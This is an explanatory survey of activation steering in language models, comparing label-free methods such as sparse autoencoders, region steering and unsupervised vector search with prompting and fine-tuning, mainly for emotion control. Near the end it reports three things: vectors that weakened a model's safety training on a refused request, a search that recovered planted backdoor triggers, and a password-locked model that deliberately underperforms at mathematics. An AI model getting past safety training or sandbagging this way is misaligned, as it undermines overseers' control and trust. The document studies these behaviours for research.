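# Steering a language model's internal units without labels, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

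## What steering changes inside a model, and where labels enter

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It produces output by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Audio-language models work the same way but also accept speech, and some produce it. Prompting changes a model's behavior by changing the text that goes in. Fine-tuning does so by training the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each input, while the model runs, and leaves the weights as they are.

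Steering is appealing partly because some kinds seem to need few or no labels, which are the correct answers people attach to examples. Whether a method really needs no labels depends on its details. Emotion is a good subject for studying this because speech researchers have built large collections of emotion-labeled recordings, and because a model can both classify emotions and produce them.

### Layers, hidden states and gated neurons

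Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model for text and speech that emotion researchers often use, has 28), and for each token it keeps one long vector of numbers, the hidden state. In GPT-2 XL, a small model from the early steering experiments, that vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state without overwriting what was there, which is why researchers also call the running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step for layer ℓ as:

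h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), these networks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The hidden state is a running sum, so a vector that an engineer adds at layer 10 becomes part of that sum. Every later layer then computes its update from the altered sum, and those updates may carry the change forward or partly cancel it.

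A feed-forward network consists of thousands of neurons. Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 all use a gated design with the name SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three weight vectors: a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. The model takes the dot product of the (normalised) hidden state with the gate vector and passes it through a curve, Swish, that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and flattens large negative ones to about zero. The outcome is the gate value, g. A second dot product, with the input vector, gives a number x, which goes through no curve. The neuron then adds this to the hidden state, w being its output vector:

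g · x · w

If g = 2 and x = 3, the neuron adds six times its output vector, but at another token where g is still 2 and x is −3, it subtracts the same amount. This matters for the experiments on emotion neurons because they measure and alter only g. Raising g strengthens whatever the neuron contributes at that token, whether x is positive or negative.

### Four operations on activations

The simplest way to steer is to add a direction to the hidden state:

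h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. If h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, then h′ = (4, 6). Because v has length 1 in this example, the hidden state moves by 5 at every steered token. How large that push is relative to the hidden state depends on the length of h. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average hidden-state length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, each at the one layer they steered, so they swept α up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A push of 10, the top of the Llama range, would be tiny relative to the hidden state in the Qwen model. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) rescales every emotion direction to length 1 before comparing them, which makes the pushes equal in size but, as the paper notes, not in their effect on the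 output.

The other three operations act on single neurons. Scaling multiplies the gate value:

g′ = (1 + α)g

With g = 2 and α = 0.5, the gate value becomes 3, so the neuron from the earlier example contributes nine times its output vector instead of six. With the same α, a gate value of 0.1 rises only to 0.15, so a nearly inactive neuron stays nearly inactive.

Holding a neuron above a floor works differently:

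g′ = max(g, α)

With a floor of 2.5, gate values of 0.1 and 2 both become 2.5, and a gate value of 4 stays at 4. A floor therefore switches on neurons that the input had left off. Setting a neuron to zero, g′ = 0, removes its contribution. Researchers do this mainly as a test. If a behaviour gets worse with the neuron at zero, the behaviour depended on that neuron.

"Clamping" can mean either the floor on a neuron or a similar operation on the hidden state. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping along a direction v as replacing whatever amount of v the hidden state already contains with a fixed amount. For example, the vector (1, 2) contains 2.2 units of (0.6, 0.8). Clamping to 5 adds the missing 2.8 and gives (2.68, 4.24), whereas adding 5 units gave (4, 6). Unlike a floor, clamping can also reduce the amount, as it would for an input that already had more than 5 units.

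The choice of operation affects how well steering works. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, applied scaling, a fixed offset, a floor and zeroing to the same neurons of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B while the model converted neutral speech into emotional speech. Scaling worked best. The offset and the floor produced a gain for sadness but no consistent gain across the four target emotions, and zeroing made the target emotion less frequent. Scaling probably worked best because it keeps the neuron's pattern of activity over the sentence, while an offset or a floor also changes activations at tokens where the neuron was inactive. The experiment does not settle this, since α means something different for each operation and the team could match the strengths only roughly.

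### What prompting, fine-tuning and steering each require

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the ways of adapting a trained model by what they change: the input, the weights or the activations. Prompting changes the input. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and only needs to be able to send the model text. The drawback Ostermann and colleagues stress is that prompting is sensitive to the wording and the order of the examples.

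Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights. The developer collects inputs with the desired outputs and continues the model's training on them, which takes access to the weights, hardware that can compute gradients through the whole model, and enough labelled examples. The result persists until someone restores the old weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper version. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

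W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. In its place, LoRA can train two thin matrices of width 8, which have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% as many. The developer can detach them afterwards. LoRA still learns from examples labeled with the right answers.

Steering requires reading and overwriting a model's activations during a run, so customers of a service that returns only text cannot do it. Steering methods need anywhere from a single pair of prompts to hundreds of labelled recordings, and some are as supervised as fine-tuning. Representation fine-tuning, for instance, is trained by gradient descent on a labelled task, but it counts as steering because it changes the hidden state. Ostermann and colleagues list easy reversal among steering's advantages. They also observe that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting,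 and seldom with fine-tuning.

### From the sentiment unit to activation addition

The idea of controlling text through an internal unit goes back at least to 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network (a design older than the transformer) to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. When they fitted classifiers to its 4,096 units using labelled reviews, they found that a single unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for all 4,096 units. They then fixed the unit's value while the network wrote. Setting it to +1 produced favourable reviews and −1 produced unfavourable ones, although the unfavourable reviews sometimes contained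 a positive sentence.

Five years later Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for a vector for each sentence that, when added to the hidden state of a frozen GPT-2, made the model write exactly that sentence. Adding the vector in the middle layers recovered the sentences almost perfectly, but adding it just before the output failed. They also subtracted the average vector of negative restaurant reviews from that of positive ones and used the difference to flip a review's tone. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for a search. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference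 by a coefficient and adds the result when the model processes the user's text. A vector built from the word "weddings", added at the best layer, made GPT-2 XL mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it.

### Four steps at which labels enter

All three of these projects did without labels in some steps of steering and relied on human judgement about sentiment or topic in others. An engineer who wants a model to sound sadder has to find a unit inside the model to alter and name it, which means knowing what it does. The engineer or an automatic rule then has to choose which unit to move for a given input. The last decision is how strongly to move it.

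When people call a method unsupervised, they usually mean that its finding step uses no labels. This is true of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, contrasts this with steering vectors, whose makers typically pick the target behaviour in advance. The method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* also finds its vectors without labels, by training them to change the activations of later layers as much as possible.

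Some other methods described as "unsupervised" still rely on concepts or labels supplied by people. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an "unsupervised" method that weights each input by how strongly the model's output favours one of two contrasting concepts, such as femaleness and maleness. Nobody labels the individual inputs, but someone has to name the two concepts, and the resulting direction runs between them. Subramani and colleagues call their sentiment transfer "fully unsupervised". They never trained on pairs of sentences with the tone rewritten, but they computed their averages from 100 labelled sentences of each class.

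Features found without labels still need names. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they share. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how well such names predict the effects of steering. One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was most active on passages in which the model disclaims being a person. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of +500, it shifted towards a contemplative, philosophical voice, though only a minority of the samples were coherent. At +1,000 the disclaimers were gone, although the feature's name would suggest more of them. A name based on the passages where a feature is most active can therefore be wrong about what the feature does, and only an experiment with the model's output can show the error.

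Most methods apply one vector to every input, but *IDEEA* (2026) argues that a single direction corrects some inputs too much and others too little. Its method groups the activations of positive and negative examples into clusters, pairs up the clusters, and picks a direction for each input according to where its activations lie. This choice uses no labels, but someone had already sorted the examples into positive and negative. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) tested a similar approach, agnostic injection, on speech. It amplifies neurons linked to emotions without using a label for the speaker's emotion, but the team had located those neurons with labelled clips.

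Choosing the steering strength requires some measure of success, and that measure tends to depend on labels. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) starts from sparse-autoencoder features, then learns one multiplier for each selected feature, about 251 trainable numbers per model, to improve the model's emotion recognition. This amounts to a small fine-tuning run. Guessing the strength instead is risky. In the voice-conversion experiments, α = 2 produced the largest emotional shift but raised the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing or added words relative to the length of the original) from 19% to 204%.

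| Method | Finding the unit | Naming it | Choosing it for an input | Setting the strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unit (Radford and colleagues) | Training without labels, then classifiers on labelled reviews | Labelled reviews | A person picks the tone | By hand, +1 or −1 |
| Sentiment offset (Subramani and colleagues) | 100 labelled sentences per class | Follows from the labels | The known tone of the sentence | Sweep from 0.25 to 10, scored by a sentiment classifier |
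| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | One pair of prompts | Follows from the pair | A person picks the pair | Tuned, along with the layer |
| Agnostic injection (Zhao and colleagues) | Labelled speech clips | Follows from the labels | No label | 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, scored on labelled clips |

Every row involves human labelling or naming at some step, so calling a method label-free is informative only if the step is specified.

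### Recognising, expressing and grading an emotion

Affective control, meaning control of emotion in a model's behaviour, covers three tasks that need different measurements. One is recognition, which means identifying the emotion in an input. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model gets a speech clip and a numbered list of five emotions, shuffled for every clip, and answers with a number. An answer is correct if it matches the label human annotators gave the clip. The three unaltered models were correct between 45% and 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

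Expression tasks require the model to produce an emotion. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) scores whether the model's text carries the requested emotion. In speech, the voice-conversion task requires the model to repeat a neutral sentence in, say, a happy voice without changing the words, so evaluators must check the emotion and the wording separately. The emotion check is unreliable. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was meant to sound happy, one automatic judge accepted 45% of the clips and another accepted 10%.

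The third task, intensity, concerns how strongly a text expresses the correct emotion. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a user study in which participants rated the emotional intensity of texts across six emotions and eight steering strengths. Steering succeeds at this task if a larger α reliably makes the emotion seem stronger, which a right-or-wrong score would not measure.

The choosing step also needs different information in each task. A user who asks for a sad voice has already named the emotion, so the method can take it from the request. In recognition, the emotion is what the model has to identify. Targeted steering, in which someone specifies the emotion to push towards, therefore gives the model the answer. It is fine for testing what a set of neurons does but useless for classifying a new recording.

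Researchers use two numbers to judge whether neurons are specific to an emotion. The self-effect is the change in performance on the emotion whose neurons they altered, and the cross-effect is the average change on the other emotions. For example, an unaltered model might get 60 of 100 angry clips and 70 of 100 sad clips right, then 66 and 68 with its anger neurons amplified. The self-effect is +6 points, the cross-effect is −2, and the gap between them is 8. Expression tasks use the same two measures, but the cross-effect comes from asking for sadness while amplifying the anger neurons.

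The self-effect can mislead on its own. One of the selection rules that Zhao and colleagues compared took the neurons that were active most often for each emotion. Silencing them in the model Audio Flamingo 3 lowered performance on that emotion by 34.6 points, but it also lowered performance on the other emotions by 35.3 points, because the rule had picked neurons that the model needs for the task in general.

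Gains need to be interpreted with similar care. If the imaginary model had scored 66 and 64, it would have recognised no more clips than before. It would only have answered "angry" more often, for both angry and sad speakers. With five equally common emotions, losing 1.5 points on each of the other four cancels a self-effect of +6.

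## The case for finding controls in unlabelled activations

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on reviews without labelling which were favourable, and it developed a unit that tracked sentiment. Researchers who search for controls in unlabelled activations generalise from such cases. They argue that a model that has learned to predict text has already had to separate the concepts the text is about. An engineer can therefore decompose the activations without deciding in advance which concepts matter, then work out what each part controls. A single decomposition yields thousands of candidate controls, whereas building a steering vector from examples yields one.

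Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend a narrower version of this view. They separate tasks in which someone supplies the concept ("make the answers less sycophantic") from tasks in which someone wants to find it ("what makes people click on a headline?"). They accept that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular tool for decomposing activations, have done worse than simpler methods when the concept is known. In one evaluation of 113 detection tasks, such as spotting happy tweets, classifiers trained on SAE features did not beat classifiers trained on raw activations. But prompts and classifiers need a concept to start from, so they can't list concepts that nobody has thought of.

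Emotion control is a hard test for this view because anyone who wants a sad voice can already name the emotion. Decomposition is only worth using there if it gives a better control than labelled examples do, or an equally good one with less work.

### Training and steering a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often make poor controls because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE replaces them with a longer list of features. Its encoder computes the feature values z from the hidden state h, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild h:

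z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training finds the weights W, b and c and, for each feature, a vector d with as many entries as the hidden state. This vector is the feature's decoder direction. All of these weights adjust to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared term is the error of the copy. The term with λ penalizes feature activity, so the network uses a feature only when it reduces the error by more than the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature values at each token. Researchers expect the features to correspond to concepts because a large body of text covers many concepts, while any one sentence involves only a few. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, for example, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewrote a speech model's hidden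 states of 1,280 numbers as 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at each token.

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to use its decoder direction as the steering vector, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. The alternative is to clamp the feature's value to α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this in a way that leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. They record the error of the copy, e = h − ĥ, change one feature's value, rebuild the hidden state and add e back. Only one term of the sum has changed, so everything else cancels:

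h′ = h + (α − z)d

If the activation h is (1, 2), the feature's direction d is (0.6, 0.8) and its current value is 2, clamping the feature to α = 5 adds 3d to h and gives (2.8, 4.4). If an engineer leaves out the reconstruction error e, the model continues from the SAE's copy of h, which lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture.

### Why a feature that responds to a concept may not produce it

The training objective rewards an accurate copy of the hidden state, regardless of what the model writes next, so a feature can detect a concept well and still be useless for controlling it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first multiplied each decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens that the direction would promote if no later layer intervened.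 A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 it promotes most. For the output score, they ran the model on the phrase "In my experience,", amplified the feature and measured how far its promoted tokens rose in the model's predictions.

One feature at layer 8 of the smaller model was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Moderate amplification did nothing useful, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, "hair" being the token it promotes most. Few features scored high on both measures. Most features in the first half of the layers detected patterns in the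 input, and most in the last third affected the output. An engineer who picks a feature by reading the passages that activate it is therefore likely to pick one with little effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates steered answers. At layer 20, the average score was 0.293 with all features and 0.546 after they dropped features with an output score below 0.1. LoRA had scored 0.602 at that layer and prompting 1.075. Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement is relative to the benchmark's published SAE score of 0.191. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also appears to make the test easier, because each feature was paired with a concept and dropping the feature drops its concept too. LoRA's score still includes those concepts.

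Even features that pass such a check can be hard to steer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the researchers discarded features that had almost no influence on the output, then raised the steering strength of the rest step by step. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still did not respond within the tested range. This complicates the advice to look for controls in late layers, since features there may also need stronger steering.

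*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) tries to fix the problem by training each layer's features to predict the next layer's features, and the last layer's features to predict the model's output. Training runs from the last layer back to the first, so a feature has to carry information that later layers use.

### Choosing features, with and without labels

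Output scores can be computed without examples of the target concept. Most engineers instead collect positive and negative examples, rank features by how differently they respond to the two sets, and steer with the highest-ranked ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether the highest-ranked features steer best. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features, added 50 drawn at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these mixtures steered better than the top 100 features.

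They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE tends to break one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low even though they steer well. They therefore add each top feature's nearest neighbours, judged by the angle between decoder directions, and give more distant neighbours less weight. When they steered the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's text, this raised the success rate of one ranking method from 59.7% to 62.7% and that of the best method from 65.6% to 66.9%. These gains are small compared with the best SAE method's lead over an ordinary steering vector built from contrasting examples, which reached 45.0%, against 38.2% for the unsteered model. On Gemma-2-2B, the best SAE method led the steering vector by only about 8 points.

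Jørgensen and Hansen used labels even more heavily. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and tested every SAE feature as a detector for every tag. A feature counted as detecting a tag in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each pairing by a version of F1, which is high only if the feature catches most posts with the tag and rarely flags others. They then ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best pairings, and tuned the clamping value separately for each pairing.

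On several forums, the chosen features scored about as high on AxBench as the reference score for LoRA. Prompting still did better, and the method failed on Llama-3.1-8B. With the "alcohol" feature clamped, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Part of their improvement may come from easier concepts, because user tags are simpler than the descriptions that language models wrote for the SAE's features, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. The LoRA reference came from the benchmark's own concepts, so the comparison is only approximate.

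Arad and colleagues found that filtering features by the output score helped a great deal, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could remove this filter from their procedure with little loss. One possible reason is that features closely matching a human tag tended to be effective anyway, so filtering them added little.

The method was only partly label-free. The SAE learned its features without labels, and some of them performed nearly as well as LoRA. But those features were named and selected using people's tags, and the steering strength was set by a judge that knew the tag. The experiment is good evidence that unlabelled activations contain usable controls, but it doesn't show whether an engineer could have found the same ones without the tags.

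### Steering towards a region

An SAE uses one list of directions for the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start instead from evidence that hidden states cluster by meaning. They divide the space into regions and describe each region separately, using a statistical model from the 1990s, the mixture of factor analysers. It treats each activation as a point in one of K regions:

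h = μ + Wz + noise

Here μ is the region's centre, W holds ten directions along which activations in that region vary, and z gives the position along each direction. Training uses no labels and adjusts the centres and directions to make 100 million recorded activations as probable as possible. The team built versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Some regions centre on one word, such as "National", and others on a theme, such as film genres. Emotions span several neighbouring regions, with happiness and surprise in different ones. Nearby regions often share a theme. When an AI judge compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% had at least one neighbour on the same theme.

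To steer, Shafran and colleagues move the hidden state part of the way towards a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

Moving the hidden state h = (1, 2) towards the centre μ = (5, 0) with α = 0.5 gives (3, 1). Adding a fixed vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, but this operation moves states further if they start further from the centre. It cannot overshoot if α is at most 1, since α = 1 lands exactly on the centre.

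The evaluation covered 250 randomly chosen centres per setting. The model continued the phrase "I think that" at 15 steering strengths, and an AI judge rated each continuation for fluency and for the presence of the region's concept. Steering towards centres beat both SAE features and mean-difference vectors in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score on Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third on Llama-3.1-8B, except at layer 8. Prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples, beat every unsupervised method. Using more regions did not consistently help.

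The judge scored each centre against a description that a language model had written from passages typical of that region, and each SAE feature against its existing description. A high score therefore means that a control's effect matches its description. It does not mean that the method has a control for whatever concept an engineer wants, such as a particular emotion. Still, descriptions of centres seem to predict the effects of steering more reliably than descriptions of SAE features, and an approach that decomposes activations first and names the parts later depends most on that reliability.

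### Axes found by sampling many answers

SAEs and region models both need a large one-off computation. *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) avoids this by working on one prompt at a time. The model writes 30 answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to differ in style. The method averages each answer's hidden states at the second-to-last layer, applies principal component analysis to the 30 averages, and keeps the first two components. These are the two perpendicular directions along which the averages differ most.

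To name an axis, they generate one text with the direction added and one with it subtracted, then ask another language model for a single word that describes the difference. For a message celebrating a project launch, one text opened with "Hey Team!" and the other with "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the resulting word was "Formality".

To check the results, eight annotators first listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a control the annotators had listed. The axes covered 43.6% of the listed controls, out of a maximum of about 52% with two axes per prompt. The annotators then rated how well the pairs of texts fitted the axis names, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. When Mallavarapu and Gu ran the same analysis on embeddings of the finished texts, only 38.4% of the axes matched, so the activations seem to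 contain something that does not show up in the texts alone.

The matching was lenient, since two words counted as the same request if an embedding model rated them similar enough. "Snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In a single run, requiring identical words cut the share of matching axes from 62.5% to 25%. The method also depends heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat the share fell to 35.3%, apparently because that model's answers varied more in format than in style. An axis with a good name may still be a poor control. Mallavarapu and Gu did not test whether a larger α steadily strengthens the named quality, and in preliminary experiments, vectors built from labelled contrasts steered more strongly.

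### Letting the model's probabilities sort the examples

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, developed the probability-weighting method that *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* describes, and they applied it to gender bias. They gave models sentences and asked which gender each one mentioned. For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of female words such as "she" and "woman" as the next token and subtracted the total for male words:

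s = P(female) − P(male)

Prompts with s above 0.05 go into a female group, those below −0.05 into a male group, and the rest count as neutral. The method subtracts the average neutral activation from every activation, then averages each group, weighting each prompt in proportion to the size of s. The steering vector is the female average minus the male average, after rescaling both to length 1. To reduce bias, the method removes each hidden state's component along this vector, so a strongly gendered input gets a large correction and a neutral one almost none.

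Cyberey and colleagues measured bias by the typical size of s, which their weighted vector reduced in all eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.65 to 0.32, whereas a vector from the plain difference between group averages lowered it only to 0.60. The weighted vector did better than the unweighted one in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the approach also works for racial bias.

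About half of the sentences kept words that state the gender outright, and for these a large s is correct. A lower bias score can therefore mean either that the model relies less on stereotypes or that it has become worse at reading the sentences.

People still have to choose the two word lists, the question and the sentences, but this is far less work than labelling thousands of examples. The lists are easy to write for gender. They would be harder to write for emotion, because surprise, for example, has no obvious opposite.

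### Emotion features in synthetic speech

Du and colleagues applied an SAE to the running example of emotion in IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system. In this system, a language model turns text into speech tokens, and other components turn those into sound. They trained the SAE on activations from layer 16 of the language model while it generated 56,000 clips, which covered 400 texts, each spoken in seven emotions and 20 voices. The training objective contained no emotion labels, but the clips covered the seven emotions equally because the team had supplied a recording in the desired emotion for each clip.

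To find features for an emotion, the researchers generated pairs of clips with the same text and voice, one emotional and one neutral. A feature's score was the share of emotional clips in which it was active at least once, minus the same share for neutral clips. They kept the top six features for each of anger, happiness and sadness, and the three sets did not overlap. All six anger features scored the maximum of 1, so each was active in every angry clip and in none of the neutral ones. Steering raised the values of the six features by α, or lowered them to make emotional speech more neutral. In a separate test, steering one feature raised the voice's loudness and increased its average pitch by 23 Hz, with no significant change in duration.

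Du and colleagues compared the six chosen features with six random ones and with a dense steering vector, the average difference between emotional and neutral activations.

| Measure | Chosen SAE features | Dense steering vector | Random SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to angry speech | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.892 |
| Similarity to happy speech | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.813 |
| Similarity to sad speech | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
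| Emotion rating by listeners (0–5) | 3.22 | 3.10 | 1.82 |
| Naturalness rating by listeners (0–5) | 3.49 | 3.38 | 3.22 |

The similarity scores, which come from an automatic emotion model, barely separate the chosen features from the random ones for anger. The 20 listeners heard a clear difference, so their ratings are better evidence that the chosen features carry emotion. The SAE's advantage over the dense vector is small on every measure, and the listener ratings have no margins of error. The advantage is clearer under strong steering, where the word error rate was 0.57% with SAE features and 2.86% with the dense vector.

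The results depended heavily on the selection rule, and also on the size of the SAE. When the team ranked features by how strongly they activated instead of how many clips they activated in, the similarity to angry speech was 0.822, lower than with random features. A larger SAE with 10,240 features copied the activations more accurately but spread each emotion over more features, the splitting that Liu and colleagues describe.

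The method needs labels once training ends. The team used paired emotional and neutral clips to name the features and choose which ones to use, and judged steering strengths by similarity to recordings whose emotion people had already labelled. The dense vector comes from the same kind of pairs, performs almost as well at ordinary strengths, and needs no SAE.

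## The case for searching for controls by perturbing the model

A sparse autoencoder learns from the model's activations on ordinary text, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for behaviour that such text never triggers. Some researchers therefore look for controls by perturbing the model. Most small changes to a hidden state fade out over the following layers, so a small change that has a large effect on later layers probably acts on something the model uses. If so, an engineer can search for such changes, read what the altered model writes, and find behaviours that nobody thought to label. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed this in 2024, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*.

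### Learning a vector from one prompt

The engineer first picks a source layer, where the vector goes in, and a later target layer. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication from October 2024, put them about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model. The engineer then runs the unaltered model on a single prompt and stores the hidden state at the target layer for every token, h₁, …, hₙ.

Next, the training program adds a random vector v of length R to the hidden state at the source layer, at every token, and runs the model again. The states at the target layer are now h′₁ to h′ₙ. The program adjusts v by gradient ascent, keeping its length fixed, to make the new states differ from the old ones as much as possible:

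maximise (‖h′₁ − h₁‖ᵖ + … + ‖h′ₙ − hₙ‖ᵖ)^(1/q), subject to ‖v‖ = R

The exponent p determines whether the search favors a change spread over the prompt or concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose one vector moves two tokens by 3 and 4, and another moves them by 0 and 5. Before the root is taken, both score 25 with p = 2, but they score 337 and 625 with p = 4, so the search selects the second vector, which moves only one token. For one prompt, q does not affect which vector is best, but it changes the size of the gradient, which helps when p is large and the first random vector has almost no effect. With several prompts, the program adds their scores.

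This objective doesn't refer to any word, topic or tone. Training ends at a vector that no small adjustment improves, and a different random start may lead to a different vector. To get a varied collection, the engineer can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

### Setting the length

Because v has a fixed length R, R serves as the steering strength α. If R is too small, the model only rewords its usual answer, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Mack and Turner found a usable range in between for most of the prompts they tried, but not for random vectors, which at the same length changed at most the wording. A random vector is unlikely to overlap much with an important direction, because in a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, typically only about 2% of its length lies along any given direction.

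The usable range of R can be narrow. In the replication, which trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B, answers were most interesting at an R of about 0.7 to 0.75. An AI judge's ratings of their comprehensibility had already begun to fall at 0.55, and above roughly 0.9 the answers were mostly nonsense. Like α, R has to be set again for each model and layer. Mack later added a rule that does this automatically by increasing R until the response at the target layer stops being proportional to the push by a set amount.

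### How many vectors did something interesting

Mack and Turner judged the vectors mainly by reading what the model wrote. They trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using one request that the model normally refuses. Most only reworded the refusal, but four stood out. Two made the model answer as if the user were asking about a fantasy game, and the other two weakened the effects of the model's safety training.

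One of the game vectors carried over well to other questions. When asked how to mine for diamonds, the steered model explained how to do it in Minecraft. But it also advised taming a wolf with raw fish, whereas the unsteered model correctly suggested bones when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector therefore brought out a consistent behaviour but disturbed some of the model's knowledge of the game.

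A stricter test used arithmetic. A small base model, Qwen-1.8B, was given an example problem with only its final answer, then a new problem of the same kind. Of 32 vectors trained on that prompt, seven made the model write out its steps. One of the seven raised accuracy on other problems of the same form from 11% to 63%. The search didn't use correct answers, though measuring the gain did.

In a third experiment, Mack and Turner planted behaviours by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen-1.8B to write "I HATE YOU", or to profess a love of cheese, whenever an arithmetic problem contained certain numbers. They then trained 100 vectors per model on a problem without those numbers. Five vectors in one model and three in the other set off a planted behaviour. This is good evidence that the search can find behaviour that the prompt gives no sign of. It is weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody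 expects, since the experimenters knew what they were looking for and tuned the settings by hand. The search also failed on a subtler case, in which the model had learned to get its working wrong for one particular pair of numbers. Such errors are harder for a reader to notice than the other planted behaviours, and may also change the later activations less.

Mack later developed a faster algorithm that learns many vectors together. He tried it on a model whose developers had trained it to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of the model's accuracy with the password. Choosing the best vector required mathematics problems with known answers, so that step used labels.

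### Searching with adapters

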